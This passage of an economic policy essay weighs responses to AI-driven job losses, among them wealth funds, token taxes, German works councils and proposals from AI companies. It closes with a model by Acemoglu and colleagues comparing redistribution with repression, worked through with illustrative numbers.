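A public wealth fund owns shares and other investments on behalf of citizens. Suppose AI companies gave such a fund $300 billion in shares. If the fund paid out 4% of its value each year, it would distribute $12 billion, or about $44 to each of roughly 270 million American adults. The clerk who lost $15,000 a year and the owner of the office would each get the same $44. Paying every adult $1,000 a year would require a fund of about $6.75 trillion.

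Starting early helps a little. If the fund reinvested everything for ten years and earned 7% a year, it would almost double, and could then pay each person about $87. The stronger argument for a fund is that it works as insurance. If AI replaced a large part of the workforce, shares in AI companies would probably be worth much more. A tenfold rise would increase the first dividend to about $440 at a time when wages were under downward pressure. But the fund would lose money if the profits went to companies whose shares it didn't own, or if companies had to pass the gains on to customers because of competition.

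A fund also complicates oversight, because the government would be regulating companies it partly owned, and strict inspection might reduce everybody's dividend. One possible advantage, according to Anthropic's 2025 paper, is that a government with a stake could influence how the companies behave. If elected trustees voted the fund's shares, citizens would gain a say over AI as well as a payment, but if the fund only collected dividends, they would have no more influence than they do now.

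### How a tax on AI use would work

Language models read and write text in pieces called tokens, each usually a short word or part of a longer one, and AI companies often charge by the token. A token tax adds a percentage to that price. *Token Taxes* proposes collecting the tax at the time of sale, in the country where the customer uses the service. This would help countries that import AI. In the earlier example, where an Irish office pays an American company $1 million a year, a 10% tax could raise $100,000 for Ireland.

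If the Irish government gave all of this to the 80 clerks, each would receive $1,250 a year. Covering their full loss of $1.2 million would take a tax of 120%. Even then, the office would save $1.8 million a year, so it would still replace the clerks.

A small tax is more likely to change an employer's decision where AI barely saves money. In another version of the example, the service cost $3.9 million and saved the office only $100,000 a year. A 10% tax would add $390,000 to the price, so the office would keep its clerks. The tax would therefore discourage the automation that adds least to productivity, and it would bring in only modest sums from the most productive automation.

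A tax on tokens would raise less money as AI prices keep falling. If competition cut the price of the service from $1 million to $100,000, a 10% tax would raise only $10,000, although the clerks had lost just as much. A translator who uses AI to keep up with her rivals would pay the tax too. A company that ran a freely downloadable model on its own computers would buy no tokens, so officials would need another way to tax it.

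To catch companies that under-report sales, *Token Taxes* suggests first verifying token counts from outside and eventually inspecting the companies' systems from within. These checks would rely partly on existing ways of monitoring computing power. Safety inspectors would need some of the same access, so building a system to collect the tax might also make it easier for a government to supervise AI.

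Anthropic's 2025 paper describes a proposal by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood that governments could tax computing hardware instead of sales to people if AI systems later came to use much of what the economy produces. Such a tax would discourage useful investment, but it might be one of the few sources of revenue left. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also suggests higher taxes on company profits and large capital gains, along with "taxes related to automated labor". These would tax the owners' gains more directly than a charge on every user would.

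### Legal status and workers' say

The companies' papers are recommendations with no legal force, and Congress would have to pass any federal tax. Politicians have made similar proposals that also have no legal force. In September 2025, Senator Mark Kelly suggested an "AI Horizon Fund", through which AI companies would pay for retraining and infrastructure. The following month, Senator Sanders's staff proposed a tax on large companies that replace workers with machines, a 32-hour week without loss of pay, and seats for workers on company boards. The data centre bill that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced would make construction conditional on workers sharing the gains.

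In May 2026, the political scientist Andrew Hall found no state or federal bill that prepared for job losses on the scale AI executives were predicting. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but President Trump can veto any new tax they pass.

Most of these plans, except the board seats, offer money but leave the decisions to governments and companies. German law shows how workers can have both money and a say in decisions. In a German company with 100 clerks, the staff could elect a works council, a body that represents them to management. If the company planned to dismiss 80 of them, the council could demand a "social plan" to compensate them, and an arbitration board could set the terms if the two sides disagreed. Since 2021, works councils have also had the right to call in an expert, at the employer's cost, when they need to assess the use of AI.

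The clerks would then receive money, have a say in how much, and have someone on their side examine the system. But a works council generally can't stop the dismissals. It represents people the company already employs, so young applicants would gain nothing from the social plan, much as future dockworkers gained nothing from the fund of 1960.

### Can AI companies design the settlement?

Hall doubts that the companies' plans can prevent a conflict, however generous they are, mainly because lasting settlements in the past have usually come from pressure by people organised enough to demand them. Franklin Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal, the US economic reforms of the 1930s, while workers occupied factories and rivals such as the Louisiana politician Huey Long promised something more radical. Britain's welfare state followed a war that had mobilised the whole country and strengthened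 its unions.

He also thinks people will distrust a plan from the companies most responsible for their losses. In Free Systems, he compares such a plan to a settlement offer made before negotiations begin. The public might accept the offer and then ask for more. He expects that after large job losses, voters would want much higher taxes than the companies propose, and possibly limits on the largest AI firms.

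TAA gives Hall's argument some support. Congress promised it years before the worst losses from trade, when few of the people who would need it were in a position to insist that Congress make the promise meaningful. But waiting also has risks. Hall accepts that voters in a crisis would demand quick answers, and that politicians would turn to whatever proposals already existed. He fears bans on AI in whole sectors, or taxes on computing power regardless of how people use it. Some measures, such as investment accounts, also work only if they start early, because an account opened after its owner has lost her job has no time to grow.

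He proposes preparing without fixing the terms. Governments and AI companies would measure job losses better, economists would test possible taxes, and companies would commit now to sharing profits if unemployment passed an agreed level. The companies have moved in a similar direction. OpenAI's April paper included automatic triggers, and in June Anthropic tied its proposals to unemployment rates of 5%, 10% and an unspecified "unprecedented" level, as Fortune (2026) reports. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic says it is less sure what to do at the highest level, but it mentions basic income, wealth funds and shared ownership.

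But a trigger based on unemployment would miss the clerks and many of the young people who settled for other work. Anthropic recommends watching wages, underemployment and workers' share of national income too, but keeps unemployment as the main trigger. A trigger based on the pay and employment of people under 25 in exposed occupations would respond much sooner. Unions and other workers' groups could help choose the measure, which would answer part of Hall's objection.

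### Slowing automation down

Some workers want to keep their work, as the Yorkshire croppers did, and no payment would satisfy them. Restricting the technology that would replace them gives them what they want, and rulers have tried this since antiquity. *Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) repeats a story about the Roman emperor Vespasian, who rewarded an engineer for a cheap way to move heavy columns but refused to use it because he wanted to keep feeding the workers who would have lost their pay. Elizabeth I gave a similar reason for refusing to support William Lee's knitting machine. The machine spread anyway, and two centuries later the Luddites were breaking machines developed from it.

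In its June framework, Anthropic says that in a severe downturn, with unemployment at about 10%, it would support rules and incentives to control how fast employers replace workers. It says these would have to apply to every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose business to the others. The same is true of countries. For example, a translator in Lisbon would gain little from a Portuguese rule if her clients could buy AI translation from another country.

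Restrictions can also win votes without protecting anyone's job. The US tariffs of 2018 and 2019 did not substantially raise employment in the areas they were meant to protect, yet people there became more likely to support Trump. Voters may have valued the tariffs as a sign that someone was on their side. A ban on AI in some occupation could be popular for the same reason, even if employers moved the work abroad. Politicians would then have little reason to replace the ban with a policy that worked.

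### Redistribution or repression

A government can also leave the losses in place and make it harder for people to resist. *AI Behavioral Science* (2026), a research agenda by social and computer scientists, cites the model by Acemoglu and colleagues as an analysis of this choice. In the model, the state acts only for the owners of capital. If enough workers revolt, the owners lose everything. Each worker has only a rough idea of the state's strength, so nobody knows in advance how many people a successful revolt would need.

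A worker has more to lose from revolting if her wage is high, and more to win if the owners are rich. In the simplest version, the owners' chance of survival is

workers' income / (β × owners' income)

where β measures how attractive a successful revolt is. The following numbers illustrate the model and do not come from the paper. Suppose β is 4, workers earn 60 and owners earn 40. The owners survive with a probability of 60/160, or 37.5%, so their expected income is 15. Automation then raises total income to 105, of which workers get 50 and owners 55. The chance of survival drops to about 23%, and the owners' expected income falls to 12.5, although the economy has grown.

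Each firm ignores this danger, because its own machines hardly change the overall risk. As a group, the owners would want less automation than the market produces. If regulation were their only tool, they would choose the level of automation that maximised wages.

They can also redistribute, by taxing incomes to pay for public services that workers would lose if they revolted. But the more of the economy automation hands to the owners, the higher the tax has to be. Repression costs a fixed share of total output, however far automation has gone. Suppose workers value public services at three times their cost, and repression costs 20% of output and leaves a 10% chance of a successful revolt. For every 100 of output, the owners can then expect:

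| Workers' share of income | Owners' expected income with redistribution | Owners' expected income with repression |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 23 | 18 |
| 30% | 21 | 45 |

The owners prefer to redistribute when workers still earn most of the income. When automation has halved the workers' share, repression pays the owners more than twice as much. It also frees them to automate further, which makes redistribution even less attractive. Acemoglu and colleagues find that as capital accumulates, the owners eventually choose repression unless the threat of revolt is very weak or repression is very expensive. Creating new tasks for workers doesn't change this. If the country starts as a democracy, the owners eventually have reason to support a coup.

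Both responses have occurred. Mexico repressed miners who feared displacement by machines, while the United States found new ways to compensate coal miners after their strikes of 1902 and 1943. However, the model isn't based on data, and its central assumption is extreme. The governors who promised to pause data centres in 2026, for example, did not act for the owners of AI companies. Workers in the model also have no union and can't bargain by threatening to strike. The model is most useful as a warning about what could happen if people lost those powers. Cheaper surveillance would increase the danger by making repression less expensive.

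It may also make repression look more effective than it is. The researcher who described AI's accountability gap warned that treating opposition to AI as a security problem would make violence more likely. Surveillance of peaceful critics, for example, could convince them that they had no legitimate way left to complain. Military pressure similarly made some Luddites more desperate in 1812.

In the example, if repression provoked enough resistance to raise the chance of a successful revolt from 10% to 60%, the owners could expect only 20 when workers earn 30% of the income. Redistribution would again be slightly better, even for a state that cared only about the owners. Police can investigate the person who shot at an Indianapolis councillor's home without collecting files on the neighbours who signed a petition against the data centre.
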